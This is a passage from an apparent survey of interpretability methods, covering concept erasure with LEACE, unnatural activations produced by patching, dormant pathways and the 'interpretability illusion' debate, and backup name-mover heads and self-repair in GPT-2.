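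The measured importance of syntactic function is 85 percentage points with repeated projection, 15 with mean projection and 7 with LEACE. A probe for syntactic function reaches only 14.3% accuracy after either mean projection or LEACE, so the extra damage from mean projection probably comes from removing something other than syntactic function.

The choice of edit can also change where a property seems to matter. When Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech from one BERT layer at a time, repeated projection removed 360 dimensions and did the most damage at layer 6, while LEACE removed 17 and did the most damage at layer 11.

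### What linear erasure leaves behind

Two classes can have equal averages and still differ. Suppose an edited component always outputs 0 for singular subjects, while for plural subjects it outputs −1 two thirds of the time and 2 otherwise. Both averages are 0, so the component linearly guards number and logistic regression gives it zero weight. But if both kinds of subject are equally common, treating every value below −0.5 as plural gives the right answer five times in six. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the related point that equal averages don't stop a linear score from ranking members of one class above the other. A network's later layers are nonlinear, so they may be able to use such a difference.

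Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can block every nonlinear readout without damaging the rest of the activation, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports that a concept becomes steadily harder to recover as its method keeps fewer dimensions, but keeping fewer dimensions also preserves less of everything else. More complicated edits do not always help. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) tested several quadratic methods and found that all of them could backfire, whereas LEACE reliably made features harder to learn.

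Linear erasure also removes part of any property that correlates with the target. If singular subjects tend to come earlier in the sentence, an activation that encodes position will have different averages for singular and plural subjects, and the edit must remove that difference too. A variant of LEACE called SPLINCE preserves the activations' covariance with a second property, but the experimenter has to know which property to protect.

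Even so, the target property may remain readable within a subgroup. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies and used the edited representations to predict each person's profession. Accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, while the typical gap between men and women in the rate of correct predictions fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when they retrained the profession classifier on the edited representations, the gap rose to 0.158. One possible reason is that men and women can have the same average representation across all biographies but different averages among nurses or surgeons. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* distinguishes LEACE's overall guarantee from one that holds within each category of the task.

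Finally, fitting the edit requires text already labelled for the property. Belrose and colleagues had no grammatical labels for the text they used with large language models, so they used an automatic tagger. Once fitted, the edit works on unlabelled text, which is easier than constructing a twin for every prompt. But it can't remove a distinction that nobody thought to label.

### Does the network recover the property?

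Some recent evidence suggests that linear erasure removes most of the information about a property that networks use. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) applied LEACE, a linear erasure method, to syntactic information in models trained for translation and semantic parsing. The results indicated that the models linearly encoded most of the syntactic information they used. After the erasure, the models were only slightly less accurate at translating single content words, which needs no syntax.

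Erasing a property at one point in a network may be less effective, because later layers can reconstruct it. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026) examined how AION-1 estimates a galaxy's redshift, which indicates its distance. Disabling the first-layer attention head that best encoded the galaxy's spatial extent had almost no effect on the estimates. When they erased spatial extent from the whole layer's output, a probe could read it again one layer later. They still conclude that the model uses spatial extent, partly because replacing each image with a compact blob of the same brightness made the estimates much worse.

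*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) found a similar recovery in Ouro, a model that passes its internal state through the same layers several times. Deleting one concept's direction during the second pass left all 42 previously correct answers intact, apparently because the model derived the concept again. Deleting the ten directions that best described the state left only 6 correct. Those ten directions contain much more than that one concept, so the second result doesn't measure how much the model relies on it.

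An unchanged answer may also mean that the network never used the deleted direction. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), a probe detected whether the small language model Pythia-70M had memorised a text. Projecting out the probe's direction at one depth removed most of the signal there, but later layers partly rebuilt it. The model kept reciting the texts, and the probability of each token fell by at most about 11% on average. Evidently, the recitation did not come from the direction the probe had used to detect memorisation.

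To prevent reconstruction, Belrose and colleagues erase the property from the input to every layer, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. They fit the edits in order because each one changes the activations that reach the next layer. In LLaMA 7B, a language model from Meta, removing part-of-speech information this way raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, whereas deleting random directions left it at 0.69. A cruder method, which doesn't adjust for correlations between features, raised it to 3.24. Belrose and colleagues conclude that using only the cruder method would have led them to overestimate the importance of part of speech.

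LEACE may also overestimate how much a model relies on part-of-speech information. Predicting tokens from their overall frequency, without using the context, gives a loss of 2.66 on the text used for the Pythia models. After scrubbing with LEACE, three of the four Pythia models did worse than this, with a loss of 3.57 for the 6.9-billion-parameter model. A predictor that lacked only part-of-speech information could still use token frequencies, so some of the damage must have another source.

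### Whether a concept is used, and how

Causal abstraction is the study of when a simple causal model faithfully describes a complicated one. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) describes an erasure experiment with three variables: the input X, the output Y, and a switch Z that is 1 if the experimenter has erased the concept and 0 otherwise. When Z is 0, Y is the network's ordinary output. When Z is 1, Y is a specified degraded output on inputs that involve the concept and the ordinary output on all others.

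Erasing the concept "dog" from a captioning network should make it describe pictures of dogs wrongly and leave its other captions unchanged. A general loss of accuracy would not fit this pattern. The experimenter must therefore say in advance which behaviour should fail and which should stay the same.

Geiger and colleagues point out that the simple model has no variable for the concept itself or the values it can take. The experiment can show whether the network uses the concept, but not how. Suppose that erasing grammatical number makes a model choose the wrong verb. The model might use number to pick the verb's form or to work out which noun is the subject, and erasing number could disrupt either process. Patching in "plural" can help tell them apart, because it should produce "are" in the first case but might lead the model to choose a different subject in the second.

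Every form of ablation also sets the switch Z to 1, although zeroing a component and projecting out one direction can degrade the output very differently. The description therefore applies only to the edit the experimenter used.

### Scarlet or red?

Before erasing a property, one must decide how narrowly to define it. Philosophers call this the question of proportionality, a term Stephen Yablo introduced in 1992. A cause is proportional to its effect if it includes all the detail the effect required and no more. In the standard example, a pigeon called Sophie, who has learned to peck at all red things and nothing else, pecks at a scarlet patch. The proportional cause is that the patch was red. "It was scarlet" is too specific, since she would also have pecked at crimson, and "it was coloured" is too general, since she would have ignored green.

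Christian List and Peter Menzies (2009) hold that only proportional causes are causes. In their view, if the patch had not been scarlet, it would have been another shade of red, and Sophie would still have pecked. So the patch's being red was a cause of the peck, but its being scarlet was not.

The same choice affects what an erasure experiment removes. A network that has learned Sophie's rule might store two numbers. The first records redness, with 1 for red patches and −1 for others, and the network pecks when this number is above 0. The second is 1 for scarlet patches and 0 for all others. The table shows how LEACE changes the first number, depending on which property is erased and which patches are used to fit the edit.

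| Patch | Original redness | "Scarlet" erased, fitted on red patches only | "Scarlet" erased, fitted on all four | "Red" erased, fitted on all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarlet | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Crimson | 1 | 1 | 1.33 | 0 |
| Green | −1 | −1 | −0.67 | 0 |
| Blue | −1 | −1 | −0.67 | 0 |

If the experimenter compares scarlet only with crimson, erasing "scarlet" leaves redness intact and the network still pecks at the scarlet patch. This agrees with List and Menzies. If the comparison includes green and blue, scarlet patches are redder than the rest on average, so the edit also removes redness and the network stops pecking. The experimenter might then conclude that the network responds to scarlet in particular. Choosing the comparison patches amounts to choosing what color the scarlet patch would otherwise have been.

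McDonnell rejects the strict view because it would make many ordinary claims false, including the claim that drinking hemlock killed Socrates. He thinks proportionality makes an explanation better but isn't required for it to be true. In his view, showing Sophie the scarlet patch did cause her to peck, although mentioning its redness explains more. He adds that List and Menzies's reading may depend on talking about properties instead of events. It sounds natural to say that if the patch hadn't been scarlet, it would have been some other colour, but much less natural to say that if nobody had placed the scarlet patch, someone would have placed a different one. Erasure edits properties, which makes the comparison with other shades harder to avoid.

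Experimenters can erase a property at several levels of detail to find the right one. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues found that erasing coarse parts of speech with LEACE lowered BERT's performance by 4 percentage points, while erasing fine ones lowered it by 23. Deleting the same number of random directions barely changed it in either case. BERT seems to rely heavily on distinctions within the coarse classes, such as the one between singular and plural nouns. On McDonnell's view, the claims that BERT uses coarse parts of speech and that it uses fine ones can both be true, but the second accounts for much more of its behaviour.

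## Replacements that put the network in a state it never enters

In the toy model of verb agreement, erasing grammatical number changes the component's output from 6 or 4 to 5, a value that no subject produces. Training therefore did not constrain how the later parts of the model respond to 5.

This undermines the reasoning behind ablation, because the measured change may come from the strange state instead of the missing component. Later parts may work badly without an input they normally receive, and parts that are inactive on every ordinary input may switch on. Suppose a later unit outputs 3 − a when a is below 3, and 0 otherwise. It outputs 0 at both 4 and 6, so it has no role in verb agreement. Zeroing the component sets a to 0, so the unit outputs 3, and the experimenter will attribute any resulting change in the verb to the component. Li and Janson would class the damage as spoofing.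 But a normally inactive unit can also push the model towards the answer the experimenter expects, and the experimenter then sees no sign of a problem.

### How far interventions stray

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, compared natural activations with those that three common methods produce. Mean-difference patching adds the difference between two class averages to an activation. Sparse autoencoder reconstruction replaces an activation with the autoencoder's approximation of it. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns one or more directions so that copying only the activation's components along them from one run into another produces the intended answer. The researchers tested the first two methods on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and DAS on a 7-billion-parameter model.

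For each altered activation, Grant and colleagues found a natural one that the intervention should have imitated. They then computed the earth mover's distance between the two sets, which is roughly the smallest average distance the points of one set must move to match the other. For all three methods, this distance was larger than the baseline distance between two sets of natural activations, even though the model often gave the intended answer. They stress that this doesn't make the methods' conclusions wrong.

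Unnatural states are hard to avoid even when every replacement value is ordinary. In the earlier example of the circle of months, suppose that two neurons hold the coordinates, with January at (1, 0) and April at (0, 1). Copying only the first neuron's value from a January run into an April run gives (1, 1). Each neuron often has the value 1, but no month gives both neurons that value, and the point lies outside the circle. Grant and colleagues prove that swapping coordinates will eventually produce an unnatural activation unless every combination of natural values is itself natural.

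Nearest-alternative replacement can also put the network in a state it never enters. A matched prompt supplies a value that the component does produce, but the rest of the run still reflects the original prompt. In the toy model, copying the plural value of 4 into a singular run combines it with singular evidence from the rest of the network, which no ordinary prompt does. Copying the entire residual stream at every position would avoid this contradiction but wouldn't show which part carries the information.

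### Harmless and pernicious divergence

An unnatural activation is harmless to many claims if what is unnatural about it doesn't affect later calculations. If the next step multiplies the activation h by a matrix W, adding any vector v in the null space of W doesn't change the result, because Wv = 0 and so W(h + v) = Wh. Changes outside the null space can also be harmless. If later parts of the network depend only on whether a number is positive, replacing 3 with 1 makes no difference, even in a run where 1 would never occur.

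Grant and colleagues call divergence pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway or prepares a change in behaviour that appears only in other contexts. They illustrate this with a small network that has three units, each of which outputs 0 if its formula gives a negative number:

unit 1 = 0.75x₁ + 0.25x₂ + 0.5x₄ − 0.5
unit 2 = x₂ − 0.5
unit 3 = x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄

The network answers A if the three outputs add up to more than 0. Class A inputs produce two possible activations, and so do class B inputs. Mean-difference patching adds the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the B activations to turn them into A activations.

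| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patched (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Patched (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The patch succeeds on both B activations. For (0, 0, 1, 1) it works through unit 1, which some A inputs also activate. For (0, 0, 1, 0) it works entirely through unit 3, which is inactive on every natural input. Someone who looked only at the network's answers would count both successes as evidence about how the network recognises A.

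The stray output of unit 3 can also cause problems later. Grant and colleagues add a third answer, C, which depends on both unit 3 and a signal from the context. After the patch, the answer changes to C once the context signal exceeds 0.75, but on natural inputs no signal below 1 has this effect. An experimenter who tests only signals of 0.75 or weaker will not see the problem.

### Dormant pathways

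A method that searches for an effective intervention may find a hidden pathway precisely because it is effective. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how with a network that copies its input x to its output. It first computes three numbers,

h = (x, 0, x)

and then outputs 2h₂ + h₃. The first number varies with the input but has no effect. The second would have an effect but is always 0. Only the third carries the input to the output.

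An input of 1 gives h = (1, 0, 1), and an input of 5 gives h = (5, 0, 5). Copying h₃ from the second run into the first changes the output to 5, as expected. Copying along the diagonal between h₁ and h₂ also changes it to 5. The two activations differ by 4 in h₁, and the patch adds half of this difference to each of h₁ and h₂, giving (3, 2, 1) and an output of 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The output changes because the patch moves part of the difference in h₁, which doesn't affect the output, into h₂, which does but is normally 0.

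A transformer's MLPs have plenty of room for this. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP's 3,072 units write a vector of only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the units' activity have no effect. Makelov and colleagues used DAS on indirect object identification (IOI) to find a direction that encodes whether the right name comes first or second. They searched an MLP that earlier work had found unimportant, located between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. For comparison, they also searched the residual stream where the S-inhibition heads write this information. The table shows how much of the logit difference each patch removed on average. A value above 100% means that the average difference favours the wrong name.

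| What they copied | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its null-space part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

For the residual stream, the null space consists of the directions that the name movers' queries ignore. Removing the null-space component makes little difference to the effect in the residual stream but eliminates most of it in the MLP. Copying the whole MLP activation even makes the model slightly more confident of the right name. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, they found a direction with an even stronger effect, which can't reflect anything the MLP had learned.

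### Illusion or discovery?

Makelov and colleagues call such a result an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom had developed DAS, reject that label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They agree that such directions will be common in MLPs, but regard this as a simple fact about the geometry of activations. Natural activations also vary within the null space, so a direction that captures real variation will usually lie partly in it.

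They support this with the copying network. Removing the null-space part of the h₃ direction leaves only 20% of its effect, so the test would reject the route the network uses. The 20% figure depends on leaving the remaining direction at its shortened length. Restoring it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, makes the patch give the full output of 5. But the diagonal direction also gives 5 after the same treatment, so the test can't separate the two in this network. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial here, since describing the three numbers along rotated axes would swap the roles of the two directions. They argue that in real models such a rotation would have to mix the activations of different components.

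Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from real models weak. The MLP patch made GPT-2 give the intended name at most 4.2% of the time, although the model gets 91.6% of IOI prompts right. In their own work on another model, DAS routinely reached about 85%. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, noting that several components contribute to the position signal, so one of them can matter even if patching it alone doesn't change the answer.

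The geometry explains why a null-space part is not in itself a reason to distrust a direction, but not why copying one direction of the MLP removed 46.7% of the logit difference while copying the whole MLP removed none. Makelov and colleagues offer another description, in which the MLP contains two directions whose effects normally cancel. They doubt that the network really works this way, since every MLP between two communicating components would need such a pair. Even if it does, the MLP as a whole does not supply the position information.

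*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains more generally how copying part of an activation can have a larger effect than copying all of it. If the output changes in proportion to the activation, the effects of copying perpendicular parts add up to the effect of copying everything. In the copying network, copying along the diagonal between h₁ and h₂ raises the output by 4, copying along the opposite diagonal lowers it by 4, and copying h₃ raises it by 4, for a total of 4. Copying one part can therefore have a larger effect than copying everything only if copying the rest moves the output in the opposite direction.

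DAS usually trains with an objective that rewards ever larger effects, which favours such parts. In the small language model Qwen2.5-0.5B, changing one learned direction just before the output shifted the verdict on a film review three times as much as copying the whole state did. Across fourteen models, training DAS to match the effect of changing the whole input brought its effect at this point close to that target. By this standard, even the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful has too large an effect, at 140.7% against 123.6%. The comparison doesn't catch every dormant pathway, though, since changing the diagonal in the copying network moves the output exactly as far as changing the whole activation does.

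### Hidden pathways with known answers

In a real model, nobody knows which successful patches work for the wrong reason. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, addressed this problem by planting hidden pathways in four language models, from GPT-2 Small to Qwen2.5-7B. They added units to a later layer and set each unit's threshold just above the highest level reached on any test prompt. The pathways were therefore inactive on these prompts and left the model's answers unchanged, but an intervention could switch them on. The tasks were verb agreement and choosing "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that".

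Liu and Chen ran each intervention with the pathways on and off. If the patched model gave the intended answer only with the pathways on, they counted the result as a success through the wrong mechanism. In three versions, the pathway pushed individual units outside their natural range. In another, every unit stayed within its range, and only the combination of values was unnatural.

They then tested several ways to detect wrong-mechanism successes without switching the pathways off. One measures how far the altered activation lies from natural ones. Another, Hidden-Pathway Contribution, clamps every later MLP unit to its range on natural prompts with the same answer and measures how much of the model's preference disappears. A variant first moves the later activity to a nearby natural pattern. The table shows the lowest and highest scores across all models and tasks. A score is the probability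 that the detector ranks a random wrong-mechanism success above a random genuine one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Unnatural units | Unnatural combinations only |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from natural activations | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Clamping later units | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Natural pattern, then clamping | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

The distance measures often did worse than guessing, which means wrong-mechanism successes tended to lie closer to natural activations than genuine ones did. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking change can alter the answer through a planted pathway, whereas the real mechanism often needs a larger change. The high scores for clamping are weaker evidence than they seem, because clamping checks specifically for unnatural units. Unnatural combinations are harder to detect, and no detector did so reliably across all models.

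When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with planted pathways that affected individual units, it readily found those pathways. On the pronoun task, 81 to 100% of its successes got more than half of their margin from a planted pathway. On verb agreement, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2, probably because the natural signal was strong enough for DAS to use instead. The share was larger in the bigger models.

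Experiments with planted pathways don't measure how often such pathways occur naturally. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successes with standard methods relied heavily on units outside their natural range. Liu and Chen also barred DAS from using the directions in which activations vary most. In Pythia-6.9B, none of the 2,232 successes with one such direction excluded looked suspicious, but in Qwen2.5-7B about 30% of the successes on verb agreement did. The same check caught 80 to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes when planted pathways affected individual units, but at most 2.6% when only the combination of units was unnatural. The low rates in unmodified models are therefore good evidence only against pathways that push individual units outside their natural range.

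### Keeping the network within its natural range

One remedy is to move the altered activation back to the nearest natural one. In the three-unit network, Grant and colleagues project the patched B activations onto the line between the two A activations. Unit 3 then outputs 0 and the network no longer outputs A, which they take to confirm that the original effect came from divergence. But the projection also removes the success that came through unit 1. Both patched activations land on (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of the two A activations, where all three units output 0, so the network doesn't classify even this average as A. A point between natural activations, like the centre of the circle of months, need not be natural.

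A learned model of activations can follow such curved or scattered shapes more closely. Liu and Chen describe how Luo and colleagues train a diffusion model (a type of generative model also used for images) on a language model's activations, then use it to move altered activations back into the natural range. This corrects the activation only at the point of intervention. Liu and Chen's results with distance measures suggest that an activation can look natural there and still set off a hidden pathway later in the network.

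Grant and colleagues change how DAS learns instead of correcting the result afterwards. They average natural activations that have the properties the patched activation should have, and penalise DAS when the patched activation differs from that average. On the 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty reduced divergence without reducing accuracy. In a small synthetic task, training on the penalty alone cut the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, with accuracy above 99% either way. The resulting directions also worked better on classes left out of training. But the penalty reduces both harmless and pernicious divergence, and Grant and colleagues say it lowers the risk of hidden pathways without ruling them out.

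Liu and Chen penalize later MLP activity that departs from its natural pattern. Without the penalty, at least 98.5% of DAS successes on GPT-2's pronoun task relied mainly on planted pathways affecting individual units. With it, under 5% did, and the overall success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. However, when they barred DAS from using the natural mechanism, at least 92% of the remaining successes still relied on planted pathways. The penalty therefore helps DAS find a natural mechanism when one exists, but is much less useful for testing whether one exists.

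### When an unnatural state is acceptable

These remedies suit an experimenter who wants to know how the intact network works. An engineer who wants to shrink a model by deleting attention heads needs to know how it will work without them. Zeroing the heads reproduces the state the smaller model will be in on every input, and the void that Paul and Hall objected to is intended. If later parts fail or idle units switch on, that is a real consequence of the deletion.

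Liu and Chen allow that unnatural activity may be acceptable when the claim is only that a set of directions is sufficient to control behaviour. Model editing is an example. The ROME method changes a fact in a model, such as the city where a landmark stands, by slightly changing the weights of one MLP. Earlier researchers had found that it works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues show that many of these edits closely resemble patches along a single direction. When they removed the null-space part of that direction, the effect almost disappeared. An edit through a dormant pathway may still be enough for someone who only wants the model to give a new answer, but its success doesn't show where the model stored the old one.

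Even a claim about deletion holds only for the contexts the experimenter has tested, because a hidden pathway may change the result in others. It also holds only while the other weights stay the same. If the engineer retrains the model after deleting heads, its later parts can adapt, and most of the measured damage may disappear.

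## Backup components and graded replacement

A network can also compensate for a disabled component without retraining. If a second component does the same job, or takes over when the first is disabled, the output barely changes and the experimenter concludes that the first component was unimportant. A better replacement value doesn't prevent this mistake, because it comes from disabling only one component at a time.

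### Two rocks and one bottle

Suppose Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. The rocks arrive together, and either one alone would have broken it. Philosophers call this overdetermination. By Lewis's test, neither throw was a cause, because the bottle would still have broken without it. Both standards for absence give this wrong answer, since Billy's rock would break the bottle whether Suzy didn't throw or threw slightly differently.

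In a related case, called preemption, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's arrives, but Billy's would have broken it otherwise. Lewis's later account of causation as influence handles this case better, because making Suzy's rock heavier would have changed how the bottle broke, while making Billy's heavier would not.

Mueller argues that both cases matter for neural networks. For example, two detectors might each output 1 for a singular subject and 0 for a plural one, and a later unit might output their sum, capped at 1. On a singular prompt, the unit outputs 1. It still outputs 1 if an experimenter replaces one detector's output with 0, the plural value, or with 0.5, the mean. Each detector therefore looks irrelevant, although the unit depends entirely on the two of them. The two components can also have different functions. In Mueller's example, one neuron detects geographical terms,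 another detects political terms, and both help a third to predict the names of countries. On a narrow set of questions, the effects of the first two neurons may be impossible to tell apart.

Preemption is easier to discover than overdetermination, because the experimenter can disable a component already known to matter and look for others that begin to affect the output. When two components overdetermine the output, disabling either one alone has no effect, so the experimenter has no known component to start from and would have to disable combinations. GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three.

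Mueller therefore recommends injecting activations as well as removing them. In the example above, setting either detector to 1 on a plural prompt raises the unit's output from 0 to 1. A component should count as a cause if removing it weakens the behaviour or injecting it produces the behaviour. This extends the combination of noising and denoising to tasks without matched prompts. However, an arbitrarily high activation could activate a dormant pathway, so it is safer to inject a value that the component takes on a real prompt.

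Mueller objects to missing even a few redundant components for the sake of a manageable search. He argues that some kinds of information may be stored redundantly more often than others, so the omissions would be systematic. He also thinks it doesn't help much that effects in networks come in degrees, because researchers usually keep only the components whose effect exceeds some threshold, and so still divide them into causes and non-causes.

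He also admitted in 2024 that nobody had yet shown true overdetermination in a large language model. Redundancy is common, as the success of methods for shrinking models suggests, but the contributions of components with similar roles usually add up, so disabling one still has a measurable effect. Preemption, by contrast, had known examples.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

The best-known example comes from indirect object identification (IOI). When Wang and colleagues disabled the name movers in GPT-2 Small, the model still favoured the right name because other heads, which they called backup name movers, compensated. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this compensation in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Zeroing the three name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight known backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Disabling the name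 movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

The list of eight depends on where the cutoff is set. As Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Wang and colleagues included the heads whose effect exceeded 2% once the name movers were removed, and called this threshold arbitrary. Only four of the eight behave much like name movers.

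In 2023 Thomas McGrath and colleagues reported similar compensation between whole layers of Chinchilla 7B, a language model from DeepMind. They named it the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that regrows its severed heads. Researchers now call the general phenomenon self-repair. Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda (2024) traced part of it to normalisation, which rescales the residual stream and so changes the strength of whatever remains after an ablation. They traced another part to a small number of late neurons that normally counteract an earlier head and do so less when it is disabled. Other researchers found a head in GPT-2 Small that suppresses whatever token the model is predicting.

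Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) dispute this in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They point out that an ordinary ablation can't distinguish a component that switches on from one that was responding to the disabled component all along.

### Disabling components twice

Conditional co-ablation, the method that Gong and colleagues propose, searches for the backups of components that the experimenter already knows. It first disables each candidate in an otherwise intact model and measures how much the output changes. It then disables all the known components together and tests each candidate again. The score is

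score = size of effect with the known components disabled − size of effect in the intact model.

Gong and colleagues measure the size of an effect by the variance of the changes in the logits of all tokens, not just the two names. They weight each token by the probability the intact model gives it. A shift that changes every logit equally doesn't affect this measure, since it leaves the probabilities unchanged. Testing the 141 heads of GPT-2 Small other than the three name movers takes 283 runs over the prompts, in addition to the ordinary run.

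They also prove that the second round of tests can be indispensable. Suppose the strength of a signal is

q + (1 − q)b

where q is 1 while the known component works and 0 when it is disabled, and b is the activation of a backup, normally 1. While q is 1, the signal is 1 whatever b is. Disabling the backup has no effect, and the gradient is zero too. A useless component with the same activation would give exactly the same readings. Once q is 0, the signal equals b, so disabling the backup destroys it. No score based only on each component's activation, gradient and individual ablation effect in the intact model could have told the two apart.

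On the IOI task, Gong and colleagues tested how well different scores ranked the eight known backups above the other heads. They report the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing gives 0.5. Conditional co-ablation reached 0.941, compared with 0.603 for single ablation and 0.665 for the best gradient-based score on the intact model. Measuring effects only after disabling the name movers gave 0.758, so most of the improvement comes from comparing the intact model with the disabled one. But only four of the eight known backups were among the top eight heads ranked by conditional co-ablation.

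The ranking depends on which components the experimenter disables first. Gong and colleagues found 16 other sets of three heads that did similar damage at similar depths. The method averaged 0.40 when it started from these sets, which is worse than guessing. To test whether the top eight heads are responsible for the repair, they also disabled the name movers while holding those eight heads at their values from the intact run. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 for random sets of eight, although the random results varied widely.

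The ranking changed little when Gong and colleagues used other replacement values.

| Replacement | Single ablation | Conditional co-ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.603 | 0.941 |
| Mean | 0.753 | 0.974 |
| Value from a random prompt and position | 0.691 | 0.961 |
| Random numbers with the usual mean and spread | 0.699 | 0.963 |

Replacement with zero gives the worst result for both methods and the largest gap between them. With the mean, the advantage of conditional co-ablation shrinks from 0.34 to 0.22. All four replacements belong to the excision standard, including the random values, which Gong and colleagues drew once per head and then kept constant. None comes from a matched prompt, so the table doesn't show whether the ranking would hold under the change standard.

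A much simpler measure, which doesn't require disabling anything, does almost as well on these heads. It ranks them by how closely the strength of their output follows that of the name movers from prompt to prompt, and gives 0.93. The IOI backups can therefore be detected in the intact model, unlike the perfectly dormant backup in the proof. Evidence from other tasks is weaker, since the scores agreed with a direct measure of repair in 11 of 12 further tests but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The method also needs a known component to start from, so it suits preemption much better than overdetermination.

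### Interactions inside a patching effect

Even when an experimenter patches a single component, the result depends on what the others are doing. Vaidyanathan and colleagues make this precise with four runs. Write F(rest, component) for the logit difference, with 1 for activations from the clean prompt and 0 for activations from the corrupted one. Then

noising effect = F(1, 1) − F(1, 0)
denoising effect = F(0, 1) − F(0, 0)
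interaction = noising effect − denoising effect.

Noising and denoising change the same component between the same two values. Their effects differ only if the component's influence depends on the state of the rest of the network. In the toy model of verb agreement, both effects are 6, so the interaction is 0. In the example with the two detectors and the capped unit, noising one detector has no effect and denoising it has an effect of 1, so the interaction is −1. If the later unit needed both detectors, noising one would have an effect of 1 and denoising it would have none, so the interaction would be +1.

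Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured these effects on 1,000 IOI prompts, using corrupted prompts with three unrelated names. The table shows four of the heads.

| Head | Noising effect | Denoising effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading name mover | 0.29 | 2.58 | −2.28 |
| An S-inhibition head | 1.21 | −0.02 | +1.24 |
| A head that helps detect the repeated name | 1.08 | 0.02 | +1.06 |
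| A head that favours the wrong name | −1.25 | −1.61 | +0.37 |

The leading name mover ranks first of 144 heads by denoising but only twelfth by noising. Restoring it in a corrupted run helps a great deal, but removing it from a clean run does little damage because the rest of the network compensates. The head that helps detect the repeated name shows the opposite pattern. Restoring it alone does almost nothing because its signal is useful only alongside others that the corrupted run lacks.

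Interactions are limited by how far the replacement moves the network. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

size of interaction ≤ change in the component × change in the rest × greatest curvature.

The changes are distances between clean and corrupted activations. The curvature measures how far the later calculation departs from a straight-line response between them. If the response is a straight line, as in the toy model, the interaction is zero however large the replacement. The response is curved if, for example, a later part multiplies the component's activation by a signal from the rest of the network. Suppose both are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Moving the component halfway to 0 halves the output in a clean run and doesn't change it in a corrupted run, so the interaction is 0.5. Moving it all the way to 0 doubles the interaction to 1.

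The formula gives only an upper limit, so the interaction could in principle shrink again if the curvature changed direction along the way. But when Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually moved six IOI heads from their clean to their corrupted values, the interactions grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved.

The choice of matched prompt affects how closely noising and denoising agree. When the corrupted IOI prompts swapped the two names, the two methods ranked GPT-2 Small's heads almost alike, with a correlation of 0.92. With three unrelated names, the correlation was 0.51 in GPT-2 Small and 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 Medium. But with smaller changes, noising can miss relevant heads. When the names were swapped, it left all four induction heads out of the top 26, although they help detect the repeated name. Both prompts contain a repetition, so patching barely affects these heads.

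Interactions between groups of heads can be large enough to reverse the sign of a group's effect. Replacing all 144 heads with their corrupted values lowered the logit difference by 3.68, less than the 4.75 from replacing only the 26 heads of the known circuit. With the circuit intact, replacing only the other 118 heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44, so they contributed to the correct answer. Once the circuit had been replaced, replacing those 118 heads as well raised the logit difference by about 1.1, so their net effect was then to push the model towards the wrong name.

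In the same experiments, three of the four listed backups most like name movers had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were disabled. Another listed backup's effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and one that normally harms performance began to help, its effect going from −0.36 to 0.24. These are total effects, measured with values from matched prompts, whereas Gong and colleagues zeroed the name movers and added up direct contributions. Which heads count as backups may depend on both the replacement values and the type of effect measured.

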